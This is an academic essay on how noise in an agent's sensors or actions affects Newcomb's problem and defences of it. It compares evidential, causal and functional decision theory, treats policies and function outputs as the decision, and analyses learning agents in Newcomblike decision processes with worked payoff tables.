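The payoff can depend on an agent's decision only if the agent has a decision that the mechanism can use. In a footnote, Yudkowsky considers one kind of noise, a seizure that sometimes makes a person perform a different act from the one she decided on. He treats the seizure as part of the mechanism that comes after the decision.

This works for a robot with a perfect sensor and a faulty arm. Suppose the fault reverses one act in ten, and the predictor knows what the robot will decide but not whether the fault will occur. If the robot decides to one-box, the predictor fills the box. The robot gets the million, plus the visible $1,000 one time in ten. If it decides to two-box, it finds the opaque box empty and gets the $1,000 nine times in ten:

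Payoff of deciding to one-box = $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $1,000,100

Payoff of deciding to two-box = 0.9 × $1,000 = $900

Each decision now has a definite payoff, and EDT and CDT still conflict if both evaluate decisions rather than movements of the arm. EDT favours deciding to one-box. CDT favours deciding to two-box because, with the contents of the box held fixed, that raises the expected payoff by $800.

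Sensor flicker doesn't fit this treatment, because it occurs before the decision. Until the robot has a reading, it has a program but hasn't decided about the boxes, so the predictor can't base its forecast on its decision. Treating the program itself as the decision would avoid this difficulty, but that is a different defence.

### Whether the restriction removes the agents under test

Neal allows the participants in a Newcomb problem to come from a limited group, such as people aged 15 to 75 or people who have read a book on decision theory. But the group must include some people who one-box, some who two-box and some who are inclined to think carefully. He says it would be ridiculous to spend 57 years asking what people should do if they aren't going to think much.

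The requirement also excludes a group of only perfectly rational people. They would all make the same choice, whichever is rational, so the predictor's task would be trivial. The predictor's skill presumably lies largely in working out how each participant will decide, rationally or not.

A class of deterministic programs can meet this requirement and can include both an EDT program that one-boxes and a CDT program that two-boxes, each of which does its full calculation. Removing the contrary policy from the transparent problem also seems harmless, because neither theory would recommend it.

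Restricting which agents the predictor must predict matters when one of the excluded policies might be rational. If the predictor fills the box for any agent that one-boxes at least half the time, the best policy is to one-box with probability one half. Limiting the class to deterministic agents removes that policy and makes one-boxing every time look best, though it pays $500 less on average.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a more serious example, Death in Damascus. Death can perfectly predict where a man will be tomorrow and will be waiting there. The man can stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and he values his life at $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares offer him, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't foresee. Following the coin would give him a 50% chance of survival. They argue that a CDT agent would irrationally refuse to buy it. Anyone who admits only agents that Death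 can predict has to give up this argument, because Death can't predict a man who uses the coin.

Neal argues that in "Newcomb insurance", a variant with a sequence of decisions, reasoning by CDT sometimes inevitably ends in a mental process whose result is effectively random. If a predictor can't foresee that result, banning unpredictable agents would exclude agents who follow CDT, the theory the problem was meant to test. The ban therefore has to be justified separately for each problem, even if it is harmless in some.

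### Whether an agent can know that it belongs

EDT uses the agent's own probabilities, so the agent needs both to belong to the class and to have good reason to think that it does. A time limit is easy to verify, because an engineer can attach a timer that stops the program after an hour. Freedom from noise is harder to verify, because a program can read its own code without learning whether the machine that runs it ever makes mistakes.

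An agent that knows it belongs to the predicted group may still doubt that the predictor is reliable about agents like itself. In Neal's game show example, an oracle asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. Neal then supposes that she has just begun her studies and doesn't know how her fellow students choose. If she considers herself typical, her choice is evidence about theirs and so about the forecast. But if she used to be a military intelligence officer, she may think the oracle has no skill at predicting people with her background, even if it is right about 99% of philosophy students.

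A predictor that is accurate on average can still be unreliable about a small group. If the oracle is wrong about 1% of the class, and former officers make up 1% of the class, the oracle could be wrong about all of them. The defence therefore needs a predictor that is reliable about every group within the class that an agent might know it belongs to. Yudkowsky assumes something close to this when he stipulates that the predictor is equally reliable whatever algorithm the agent uses.

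A deterministic program can know that it belongs to the class without knowing what it will choose. Lloyd argues that even an agent with a time limit can't know its decision in advance without effectively simulating the whole process that leads to it. So the program can still treat one-boxing and two-boxing as open possibilities and consider what each would indicate about the forecast. But *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* points out that ordinary Bayesian probability can't by itself represent uncertainty that comes only from limited computing power. EDT would need some account of such uncertainty to yield precise advice for this program.

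### Rare noise

Limiting the predictor to agents that are strictly free of noise would exclude every physical machine. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators adding 6288 and 1048. If one displays 7336, the other almost certainly will too, but a cosmic ray could strike a circuit and change the result. They say an imperfect model or a nondeterministic agent weakens the connection between prediction and choice without eliminating it.

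A more realistic restriction would admit noisy agents as long as the noise rarely changes their choice. The light-sensing robot has a cut-off at 100 and a flicker of −4 to +5. The flicker never changes its choice in a room with a true brightness of 95 or below, where it always one-boxes, or 105 or above, where it always two-boxes. At 96 the flicker changes the choice one time in ten, and at 100 half the time. Whether the robot qualifies therefore depends on the room as well as its program.

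If noise reverses a program's noise-free choice with probability ε, whichever choice that is, then a predictor that forecasts the noise-free choice is right with probability 1 − ε about every agent in the class. With ε = 0.01, its overall accuracy is 99%.

The conditional accuracies also depend on how many agents would one-box without noise. If h is that proportion:

r₁ = h(1 − ε) / [h(1 − ε) + (1 − h)ε]

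r₂ = (1 − h)(1 − ε) / [(1 − h)(1 − ε) + hε]

In the first formula, the numerator counts agents that one-box as forecast, and the denominator adds those that one-box only because of noise. The second does the same for two-boxing. The results for ε = 0.01 are:

| Proportion that would one-box without noise | r₁ | r₂ | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.999 | 0.917 | 0.916 |
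| 99% | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 99.9% | 0.99999 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This sharpens Neal's requirement that the class include people who make each choice. To keep r₂ high, the share of two-boxers has to be large compared with the rate at which noise turns one-boxers into two-boxers. When the share and the rate are equal, as in the third row, half of all two-boxing is accidental and the predictor is wrong about that half.

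The same table applies to a single program that hasn't finished its calculation, if h is now the program's probability that its noise-free choice is to one-box. D stays above 0.001, so EDT favours one-boxing, until h reaches about 99.999%. Beyond that point, two-boxing would almost certainly be an accident that the predictor hadn't foreseen, so EDT favours two-boxing. But a program that began to favour two-boxing would have reason to doubt that its noise-free choice was to one-box.

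The doubt EDT needs is roughly a thousandth of ε, so it shrinks as the noise gets rarer. If the noise reverses one choice in a million, a doubt of one in a billion is enough, but some doubt is always needed.

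## Treating the policy as the decision

The light-sensing robot hasn't decided anything when the predictor examines it, but it already has a policy. A policy is a rule that maps every possible input to a choice, or to probabilities of choices. Some defenders of Newcomb's problem therefore make the forecast depend on the policy, and ask which policy is best. They can include noisy and contrary agents, because later noise can't change the policy the predictor examined.

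### Separate nodes for the policy and the act

MacDermott and colleagues make this idea precise with their causal graphs, in which each variable has a node. The arrows cannot form a loop, because the calculation of probabilities starts at the nodes with no incoming arrows and works forwards.

A simple graph of the ordinary problem has arrows from the act and the forecast to the payoff. It doesn't explain why the act and the forecast are correlated, since neither causes the other. One remedy is to add a node for the agent's predisposition, with arrows to both. MacDermott's group instead use a mechanised graph, which gives every variable an extra node for its mechanism. The mechanism sets how the variable responds to its causes, and the mechanism of the act is the agent's policy. For transparent boxes, the arrows run as follows:

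- from the policy to the act, because the policy sets how the agent responds to what it sees;
- from the policy to the mechanism of the forecast, because the predictor studies the policy;
- from the mechanism of the forecast to the forecast;
- from the forecast to the act, because the agent sees whether the box is full;
- from the act and the forecast to the payoff.

These arrows lead from the policy to the forecast and on to the act, but none leads back to the policy. If the predictor forecast the act itself, an arrow from the act to the forecast would form a loop with the one from the forecast to the act. Without that loop, any probabilities for the forecast given the policy combine with any probabilities for the act given the policy and the forecast into one consistent description. A claim that the predictor is 99% accurate about policies therefore can't conflict with anything the agent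 does.

The graph also shows why D is zero for an agent that knows its own program. With opaque boxes, the act and the forecast are connected only through the policy, so the act is evidence about the forecast only if the agent is unsure of its policy.

### Predicting the response to a full box

In MacDermott and colleagues' version with transparent boxes, the predictor fills the box if and only if it forecasts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full. This rule gives each of the four noise-free policies a definite payoff. The last column is for a predictor that forecasts the agent's response to a full box correctly 99% of the time, whether that response is to one-box or two-box.

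| Policy | Response to a full box | Payoff with a perfect predictor | Expected payoff with a 99% accurate predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | One-box | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Always two-box | Two-box | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| One-box only if full | One-box | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| One-box only if empty | Two-box | $0 | $10,010 |

Suppose the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box. If the agent one-boxes only when the box is full, the predictor can no longer make either forecast and be right, because only the forecast of one-boxing is correct. The contrary agent, which one-boxes only when the box is empty, can no longer make the forecast false. The predictor forecasts that this agent would two-box on seeing a full box, and so leaves the box empty. The agent then one-boxes and gets nothing, but the forecast is still correct because it was about a full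 box.

This changes what it means for the predictor to be accurate. When the box is empty, the agent never sees it full, so its act doesn't show whether the forecast was right. Someone who compared forecasts of one-boxing and two-boxing with what agents did would count the contrary agent as a failed forecast. An engineer can test the forecast for a program by running a copy with the input for a full box, but there may be no way to find out what a person would have done. The revised rule therefore suits programs better than people, but it gives up the statistical claim that the predictor's forecast usually matches the act.

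### Noise as an extra observation

Because MacDermott and colleagues treat randomness as something a deterministic agent observes, the robot's flicker can have its own node in the graph, with an arrow to the act. If the predictor has access to the flicker, another arrow goes from the flicker to the forecast. The blind and peeking predictors are both right 90% of the time, but their graphs differ, so anyone who draws the graph has to specify whether the predictor has access to the flicker, which can't be determined from the accuracy figure.

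*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) instead defines an agent by the values of all the background factors that the model doesn't explain. On this definition, a robot whose flicker is +5 and a robot whose flicker is +2 are different agents, each with a definite choice, and the 90% describes a population of robots. This makes averages convenient to calculate, but the predictor still can't tell which of these agents it is examining.

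Once noise counts as an observation, the predictor could forecast the response to one particular reading. Suppose it fills the box if the robot would one-box on a reading of 96, the true brightness of the room. The robot would do so, so the box is always full and the robot's expected payoff is $1,000,100. The predictor would also fill the box for a program that one-boxes on a reading of exactly 96 and two-boxes on every other reading. That program two-boxes on nine of the ten flicker values, so its expected payoff is $1,000,900. Forecasting the response to a single observation works for transparent boxes because there are only two possible observations. When noise produces many possible inputs, a policy can one-box on the input that the predictor considers and two-box on the others.

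Noise also makes the phrase "on seeing the box full" ambiguous. Suppose the contrary agent looks through a camera that reports the wrong contents once in 100 times. If the phrase means that the camera reports a full box, the agent would definitely two-box. The predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent expects $10. If the phrase means that the box really is full, the agent would one-box with probability 0.01. A predictor that fills the box with that probability gives it an expected payoff of:

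0.01 × $1,000,990 + 0.99 × $10 = $10,019.80

So even when the forecast depends on the policy, an author still has to give a rule for agents that could choose either option. Once the author states that rule, every policy has one expected payoff, however noisy or contrary it is.

### Rewards that depend on the policy

Bell and colleagues build a general model, the Newcomblike decision process, from the same idea. Researchers usually model a learning agent's environment as a Markov decision process, in which the agent's situation and act determine the probabilities of the next situation and of the reward. In a Newcomblike decision process, these probabilities can also depend directly on the agent's policy.

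They give the example of a self-driving car. An engineer might randomise whether a car drives carefully or aggressively each day, and find that careful driving prevents enough collisions to justify the slower journeys. But if the company then sells many cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn this and start cutting in front of them. The experiment couldn't reveal this effect because drivers respond to the policy they know a car follows, and they didn't know which style the test car was using that day.

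In the researchers' version of Newcomb's problem, the visible box is worth 5 and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. The environment fills the opaque box with probability p, the policy's probability of one-boxing. The expected rewards are:

One-boxing = 10p

Two-boxing = 10p + 5

Following the policy = p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

Given any policy, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing. But the expected reward for following the policy rises with p, the probability of one-boxing, from 5 for an agent that always two-boxes to 10 for one that always one-boxes. The model also specifies a reward for acts the policy never performs, so comparing the two acts doesn't require dividing by zero, even when p is 1.

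A policy is strongly ratifiable if every act it performs with positive probability has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows the policy. In Newcomb's problem, only always two-boxing meets this condition. Always one-boxing is the best policy, but an agent that follows it would earn more, 15, by two-boxing. The term comes from ratificationism, the view that a decision is rational only if the agent still considers the chosen act best after taking the decision into account. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires this.

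Bell and colleagues prove that a strongly ratifiable policy always exists if the process is continuous, meaning that small changes in the policy's probabilities produce only small changes in the probabilities of rewards and situations. They think many real cases meet this condition. For example, an environment with access to an agent's source code may only be able to estimate the probability of each act by running the code repeatedly, and the chance of each estimate changes smoothly with the policy.

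Death in Damascus shows that without continuity, a problem may have no ratifiable policy. Suppose Death goes to whichever city the man is more likely to choose, and to Damascus if the probabilities are equal. If the man stays in Damascus with probability 1/2 or more, Death is there, so leaving is better. If he stays with a lower probability, Death is in Aleppo, so staying is better. Whichever policy he follows, he may perform an act that isn't the best one given that policy, so no policy is ratifiable. The problem is still well posed, because every policy and every act has a definite payoff, and ratifiability is a condition on good choices rather than on problems.

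### What learning agents converge to

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate the reward for each act from experience and come to prefer the act with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner keeps trying every act, and its estimates become accurate whenever its policy settles, it can settle only on a strongly ratifiable policy. In Newcomb's problem, it can therefore settle only on always two-boxing, which earns 5, although always one-boxing would earn 10.

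The learner compares acts while its policy stays nearly the same. Whatever the policy, the learner finds that two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing, so it two-boxes more often. The environment then fills the box less often, which lowers the reward for both acts but leaves the difference between them at 5. A learner that stops trying two-boxing early enough could settle on one-boxing. If a learner stops exploring, the theorem requires only that its policy be weakly ratifiable, meaning that all the acts the policy performs earn the same expected reward. Always one-boxing meets this condition because it performs only one act.

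Some learners can't converge on any policy. In their version of Death in Damascus, the man's only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2. An epsilon-greedy learner chooses the act with the highest estimate except in a small share of random trials, so it never gives the two cities equal probability and can't converge. A softmax learner gives acts with higher estimates a higher probability, so it can mix them. But the researchers also constructed a problem with three acts in which a softmax learner almost surely never converges.

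Their experiments show that the learner's settings matter too. They changed Death in Damascus so that meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, while avoiding him is still worth 10. The best policy is then to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, which is also the only ratifiable policy. A softmax learner has a "temperature" that controls how evenly it spreads its choices, and the researchers lowered it at different speeds. They ran 20,000 trials at most speeds and 510,000 at each speed in a narrow range they examined more closely. They counted a trial as a success if the learner valued going to Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds. A learner that always went there would value it at about 5, compared with 6.67 under the best policy. The learner reliably found the best policy when the temperature fell slowly enough.

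They had less success with rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the learner's probabilities, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −10. In five runs with a softmax learner and five with an epsilon-greedy learner, the choices kept changing. The epsilon-greedy learner favoured one act and then another for longer and longer periods. The researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that neither kind of learner ever settles down in this game.

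Aryal and colleagues built an agent that assigns values to whole policies instead of acts. An infra-Bayesian agent can consider a set of possible environments without assigning probabilities to them, and it judges each policy by its expected payoff in the worst of them. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the visible box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The predictor again knows the policy's probability p of one-boxing and has accuracy α. The expected payoff rises with p if α is above 0.55 and falls with p if α is below 0.55. At exactly 0.55, every policy is worth $5.50. The agent compared a range of values of p and consistently picked the best one, so it always one-boxed when α was above 0.55 and always two-boxed when α was below it. The results are averages over 1,000 episodes.

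This experiment confirms that the program maximises correctly, but it doesn't show that an agent could learn to one-box, because the researchers gave the agent the payoff table and the predictor's accuracy. Judging policies by the worst case also made no difference, since the agent knew exactly which environment it was in. The researchers say the agent one-boxes for the correct reason, whereas EDT one-boxes without modelling the causal structure. The payoffs can't support that claim, because any agent that chose the policy with the highest expected payoff would have done equally well.

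### Whether the decision comes before the prediction

A programmer can choose a program's policy before the predictor arrives. But to use the policy to advise the agent itself, a defender has to explain how the agent's own decision could influence the forecast. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) offers an explanation that doesn't require causes to work backwards in time. Spohn had long been a two-boxer and still accepts causal decision theory.

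Spohn distinguishes the act from the decision, which he defines as the whole combination of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention to do something. The philosopher Ellery Eells had made a similar distinction, but thought that some earlier cause influenced both the forecast and the decision. On that view, an agent that knows its decision learns nothing more about the earlier cause from its act, so it should two-box. Spohn instead proposes that the decision itself causes both the forecast and the act. Deciding to one-box then causes the predictor to be more likely to fill the box, so CDT recommends it.

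Spohn thinks his case is clearer in the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner will check your intention, and you don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. At noon you will have no reason to drink it, so it seems you can't intend to. Spohn replies that you can decide before midnight, and that being truly decided includes refusing to reconsider, so you get the $10,000 and drink the toxin at noon.

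The scientist asks for an early decision, but people in Newcomb's problem may not hear about the boxes until they are standing in front of them. Spohn suggests that such a person may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating. He compares this commitment to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which people hold without having considered it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. The comparison works for someone whose general views already imply one-boxing, but it is less convincing for someone who finds the arguments evenly balanced and changes her mind twice before choosing.

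*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) lists Spohn among several writers who think that deciding to one-box influences the box's contents in more than an evidential sense, though they don't all explain the influence in the same way. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also arrives at one-boxing, but by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model.

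There is a stronger argument if the predictor is perfect. Once the laws of nature and the agent's state settle everything it will do, it has no decision left to make. When it reaches for the boxes, it is at an execution node, only carrying out what was settled earlier. The true decision node must come before the predictor's scan. To see the appeal of this, imagine that you have to submit a program to choose for you, and that a skilled programmer will read it before filling the box. One-boxers and two-boxers would agree that you should submit a program that one-boxes. If the programmer sometimes filled the box at random and the program could tell when, they would also agree that it should one-box when the contents depend on the prediction and two-box when they are random.

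This agreement doesn't settle Newcomb's problem, because CDT already recommends submitting the one-boxing program. You submit it before the programmer fills the box, and it causes the box to be full. Two-boxers disagree only about what to do once the box has been filled. According to the argument, that question can be dismissed because nobody can still decide anything at that stage. But a deterministic program still has to compare the acts to reach its choice. It seems reasonable to call that deciding, even if someone else could do the same calculation sooner.

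The execution-node argument also fails by its own standards for a noisy agent. When the predictor scans the robot, the flicker hasn't happened yet, so the robot's state doesn't determine its act. Spohn's account requires only that the decision strongly influences the forecast. If adopting the program counts as the robot's decision, the program influences both the forecast and the act, while the flicker influences only the act.

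### Which policy to have and which act to choose

The main objection to treating the policy as the decision is that it changes the question. In Newcomb's problem, the agent must choose an act when the box is already full or empty. An agent that learns one policy pays better than another may still not know what to do at that point.

In the mechanised graph, CDT's recommendation depends on whether it evaluates an act or a policy. To evaluate an act, CDT sets the act and ignores the arrow from the policy to the act. The forecast stays the same, so two-boxing is better by $1,000. To evaluate a policy, CDT sets the policy, and the forecast changes with it, so one-boxing is better. MacDermott and colleagues find that EDT and CDT both recommend one-boxing, whether the boxes are opaque or transparent, if they evaluate policies without taking account of what the agent observes. The question about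 policies is therefore well posed, but it doesn't distinguish EDT from CDT. The two theories still disagree about the act, provided the agent doesn't know its own policy too well.

The timing of the policy choice also matters. Neal's remark that CDT recommends p = 0 against Aaronson's predictor is correct if the agent chooses p after the predictor has filled the box. If the agent chooses p before the predictor examines it, the choice affects the contents, and CDT recommends p = 1. The arrow from the policy to the forecast represents the earlier choice. An agent already standing in front of the boxes can only make the later choice, unless that choice can influence the forecast other than through ordinary causation.

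MacDermott and colleagues point out that evaluating policies isn't enough to make an agent one-box in the transparent problem. An agent that has seen a full box and asks which policy is best, given what it sees, will choose one that two-boxes. To one-box, it must also set aside what it has seen. They argue that it should, because agents that two-box on seeing a full box expect only $11,000. EDT and CDT agents would both accept a binding commitment to one-box if the box is full, since it would raise their expected payoff to $990,010. An agent that acts as it would have committed to act gets the same expected payoff without the commitment.

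This is a strong argument for being or building such an agent, but it is weaker as advice to an agent that sees a full box. The $11,000 average includes cases where the box is empty. This agent can see that its box is full, so it would get $1,000 more by two-boxing. A defender of the policy has to say that rational agents should sometimes choose by averages over situations they know they aren't in.

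Sjölander suggests a more exact meaning for the claim that one decision theory does better than another. He uses separate variables for the theory an agent follows and the agent's act, and he compares how well a population would do on average if someone imposed each theory on it, for example through education. A government choosing what schools should teach would want to know this. But this method still compares policies, so someone who disputes whether a policy's success justifies the act it recommends won't accept it as the standard.

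Neal objects more directly to Spohn's claim that the agent decided before the prediction. People can reconsider a long-held view and reach a quite different conclusion, and Neal makes this freedom a condition of Newcomb's problem. He also requires that participants have plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. Otherwise, most of their thinking might happen early enough to influence the prediction, and EDT and CDT might no longer conflict. Spohn's agent refuses to reconsider, so by these conditions it isn't facing the standard problem.

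Someone who treats the policy as the decision can reply that a policy includes how an agent reconsiders. Suppose a program at first intends to one-box, spends an hour reviewing the arguments, and then two-boxes if it finds the arguments for two-boxing better. A predictor with a copy of the program can run the review too. If the review ends in two-boxing, the program had a two-boxing policy from the beginning, whatever it first intended. Neal says that the freedom to reconsider doesn't require indeterminism, so this program can have all the freedom he asks for. His objection works against the idea that everyone has already made up their mind, but it doesn't show that the predictor can't predict the outcome of later thinking.

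Noise makes this reply less complete. If the review depends on a random event that happens after the prediction, such as which argument the program retrieves first, the policy fixes only the probability that the program will switch to two-boxing. Suppose that probability is one in ten. If the predictor fills the box in proportion to p, the program's expected payoff is $900,100, compared with $1,000,000 for a program that never switches. A programmer would therefore have good reason to remove the review. But on a run where the program does switch, it gains $1,000 by switching, and the predictor could not have foreseen the switch.

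Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar worry about an agent that is nearly certain it will one-box. Such an agent is 99% certain that the box is full, so it might seem that the agent should reconsider and take both boxes. They reply that when the agent imagines two-boxing, it should also imagine that the box is probably empty, because the prediction and the act depend on the same function. This reply requires a kind of dependence that isn't physical causation, but it doesn't require the agent to have decided before the prediction.

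## Treating the output of an abstract function as the decision

Another defence of Newcomb's problem rests on the non-causal dependence that Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to. It treats the decision as the output of a mathematical function, rather than as the physical act or the whole policy. If the predictor simulates the agent, the agent and the simulation compute the same function, so its output determines both the act and the forecast. Noise makes this view hard to apply, because the function may receive different inputs in the agent and in the simulation.

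### The rule and the dependence behind it

Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the function that it and any simulation of it compute. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two physical systems "subjunctively depends" on a function when both compute it. Levinstein and Soares say in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) that such systems have identical results for logical rather than causal reasons.

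Causal dependence counts as a special case. If a scribe in Paris copies down whatever a calculator displays, she would have written something different if the output had been different. A coincidence doesn't count, so if calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead wouldn't have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

The rule is:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a with the highest value of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

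P stands for the agent's probabilities, x for what it has observed and V for the payoff. G is a graph of which variables depend on which, including logical dependence. The "do" operation sets one variable, recalculates everything that depends on it and leaves the rest unchanged. CDT applies this operation to the physical act, while FDT applies it to the function's output. The rule refers to itself, which is harmless because an agent can have a variable for its own output without yet knowing its value.

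With a predictor that is 99% accurate for either choice, FDT and EDT both assign an expected $990,000 to one-boxing and $11,000 to two-boxing. They disagree in the smoking lesion problem, which resembles Nozick's example of the gene and the academic career. In this imaginary case, a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also tends to give them a fatal cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. EDT in its simplest form recommends abstaining, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. FDT holds the lesion fixed, because the lesion doesn't compute the agent's function, and recommends smoking, as CDT does.

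Yudkowsky and Soares represent the noise in their model of Newcomb's problem with a single variable, which makes the prediction accurate with probability 0.99 whatever the agent's function outputs. If the agent's input is noisy, the accuracy depends on how the noise reaches the agent and the simulation, so it can't simply be assumed.

### Noise outside the computation

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, a forerunner of FDT, Yudkowsky represents the decision as the output of an abstract computation that several physical processes may carry out. He uses one variable for that output and a separate variable for what each process does. If two calculators are adding the same numbers, a cosmic ray can therefore change what one displays without changing the sum or what the other displays.

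Suppose a robot and the predictor's copy of it compute the same output, but each then has an independent 1% chance of a fault that reverses it. If the output is to one-box, the copy has a 99% chance of one-boxing and the robot has a 1% chance of taking the visible $1,000 by accident, so the expected payoff is $990,010. If the output is to two-box, the expected payoff is $10,990, so one-boxing is the better output.

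Under EDT, a robot that already knows the output should two-box, because only the two independent faults can still vary. FDT considers a change in the output itself, which would affect both machines, rather than using the act as evidence. Independent noise of this kind therefore doesn't undermine the third defence, although FDT now disagrees with both EDT and CDT, which agree with each other in this case.

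### Programs that receive different inputs

Wei Dai, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), makes the input explicit. A program S receives a string X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output Y. Dai treats the world as a larger program that calls S, possibly in several places. Choosing Y for X determines what every call to S with input X returns. It also has consequences for other programs that are logically related to S, such as those that give the same outputs as S for all inputs or only for some. This idea became known as updateless decision theory.

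Dai's example is counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. In Dai's code, the predictor evaluates S on the input "heads" even when the coin has landed tails. Paying on heads is worthwhile if it raises the probability of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point, since a hundredth of $10,000 is $100.

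The predictor in this example uses exactly the input that the agent would receive on heads. With a noisy sensor, the two inputs may differ. If the agent receives x and the simulation receives x′, the agent's choice is f(x) and the forecast is f(x′). These are values of one function at two different inputs, just as 6288 + 1048 and 6288 + 1049 are different sums. Even if two calculators do these sums perfectly, supposing a different answer to one sum doesn't determine what the answer to the other would be.

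### The threshold robot

A robot measures a noisy radio signal and one-boxes if the reading is above a threshold. The noise is Gaussian, and the true signal lies two standard deviations above the threshold. The predictor runs one copy of the program on the same signal with independent noise, and fills the box if the copy one-boxes.

A Gaussian variable falls more than two standard deviations below its mean with probability 0.023, so the robot one-boxes with probability 0.977, and so does the copy. They agree if both one-box or both two-box:

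0.977² + 0.023² ≈ 0.956

The full probabilities are:

| | Copy one-boxes | Copy two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot one-boxes | 0.9550 | 0.0222 |
| Robot two-boxes | 0.0222 | 0.0005 |

The copy one-boxes with probability 0.977 whichever choice the robot makes. The two agree on more than 95% of runs only because each is so likely to one-box, and two independent coins that each land heads 97.7% of the time would agree just as often. As with the copying predictor, the two choices are statistically independent given the program and the signal, so D is zero and EDT favours two-boxing.

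For an observer who thinks the signal equally likely to lie two standard deviations above or below the threshold, D is about 0.91.

Whether FDT can do better than EDT here depends on which of the program's outputs we change when we suppose a different output for the robot's reading. We could change the output for that exact reading alone or for a whole range of readings. The table assumes that the robot takes its own reading as given and that the program's outputs for readings outside the range stay fixed.

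| Readings whose output changes together | Chance that the copy's reading is among them | Gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| All readings | 1 | $999,000 |
| All readings above the threshold | 0.977 | $976,250 |
| All readings below the threshold | 0.023 | $21,750 |
| A range 0.01 standard deviations wide, at the true signal | 0.004 | $2,989 |
| A range 0.001 standard deviations wide, at the true signal | 0.0004 | −$601 |
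| One exact reading | 0 | −$1,000 |

The gain from one-boxing is $1,000,000 times the chance in the middle column, minus the $1,000 given up. On a typical reading, the robot should one-box if the sensor rounds to hundredths of a standard deviation but two-box if it rounds to thousandths. It is hard to believe that the rational choice depends on an extra decimal place in the sensor's output.

### Averaging over readings

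FDT's own rule avoids this result because it doesn't condition on the reading. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that a CDT agent responds to an observation by updating its probabilities, whereas an FDT agent changes which output it imagines setting. The probabilities in FDT's rule still cover runs in which the robot observes something else. Dai's theory doesn't update on observations either.

This changes the calculation for a narrow range of readings. Let q be the chance that a reading falls in the range, which is the same for the robot and the copy. One-boxing on those readings costs $1,000 on the runs where the robot gets one of them, and it gains $1,000,000 on the runs where the copy does:

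Average gain = q × $1,000,000 − q × $1,000 = q × $999,000

The gain is positive however narrow the range is. FDT therefore recommends one-boxing on every reading, and the sensor's precision no longer matters. The robot and its copy don't need to receive the same input, as long as each reading is about equally likely to reach either of them.

The drawback, as in the transparent Newcomb problem, is that the agent chooses by an average that includes runs it knows it isn't in. A robot that has read 2.3 can be almost certain that its copy read something else, so one-boxing almost certainly costs it $1,000 and gains it nothing.

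This disadvantage disappears if the copy, like the simulated people in Neal's example, can't tell that it is a copy and wants the robot to do well. An agent that reads 2.3 is then equally likely to be the robot or the copy, so one-boxing has a half chance of gaining $1,000,000 and a half chance of costing $1,000.

Changing one reading at a time also fails against some predictors. If the predictor fills the box whenever the program's chance of one-boxing is at least one half, no single reading affects the forecast, so two-boxing looks better on every reading. But a program that two-boxed on every reading would find the box empty. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say their preferred version of FDT compares whole policies. Comparing whole policies solves the problem, but it also makes the third defence much the same as the defence that treats the policy as the decision.

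### Grouping inputs and finding a noise-free core

A defender of treating the function's output as the decision could instead group together all inputs that pose the same problem. The strength of the radio signal doesn't affect the prizes or the predictor's rule, so a program could translate every reading into one description, such as "Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes", and choose based on that description. The robot and its copy would then always make the same choice.

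This is a sensible way to build a robot, but it doesn't describe the threshold robot, whose program treats strong and weak signals differently. Grouping the readings makes the agent predictable by removing the influence of noise, so the approach comes close to admitting only deterministic agents. The grouping is also harder to apply if the signal carries some information. If a stronger signal indicated a slightly larger prize, every reading would pose a slightly different problem, and there would be no obvious place to divide the readings into groups.

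Some defenders of FDT offer a test for differences in input that don't affect the decision. For example, twins might play a Prisoner's Dilemma with one in a red room and the other in a blue room. If exchanging "red" and "blue" throughout a valid run of the program always produces another valid run, the program must make the same choice in both rooms. This proves that the choices match without requiring identical inputs or relying on a statistical correlation. The threshold robot fails the test because exchanging a reading above the threshold for one below it changes the result of the comparison.

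The other repair treats the decision as the output of a noise-free core, which is the choice the program would make on the true signal. Noise reverses this choice with probability 0.023 in each machine. If the core one-boxes, the expected payoff is about $977,273, and if it two-boxes, about $23,727. Both payoffs are definite, and the core should one-box.

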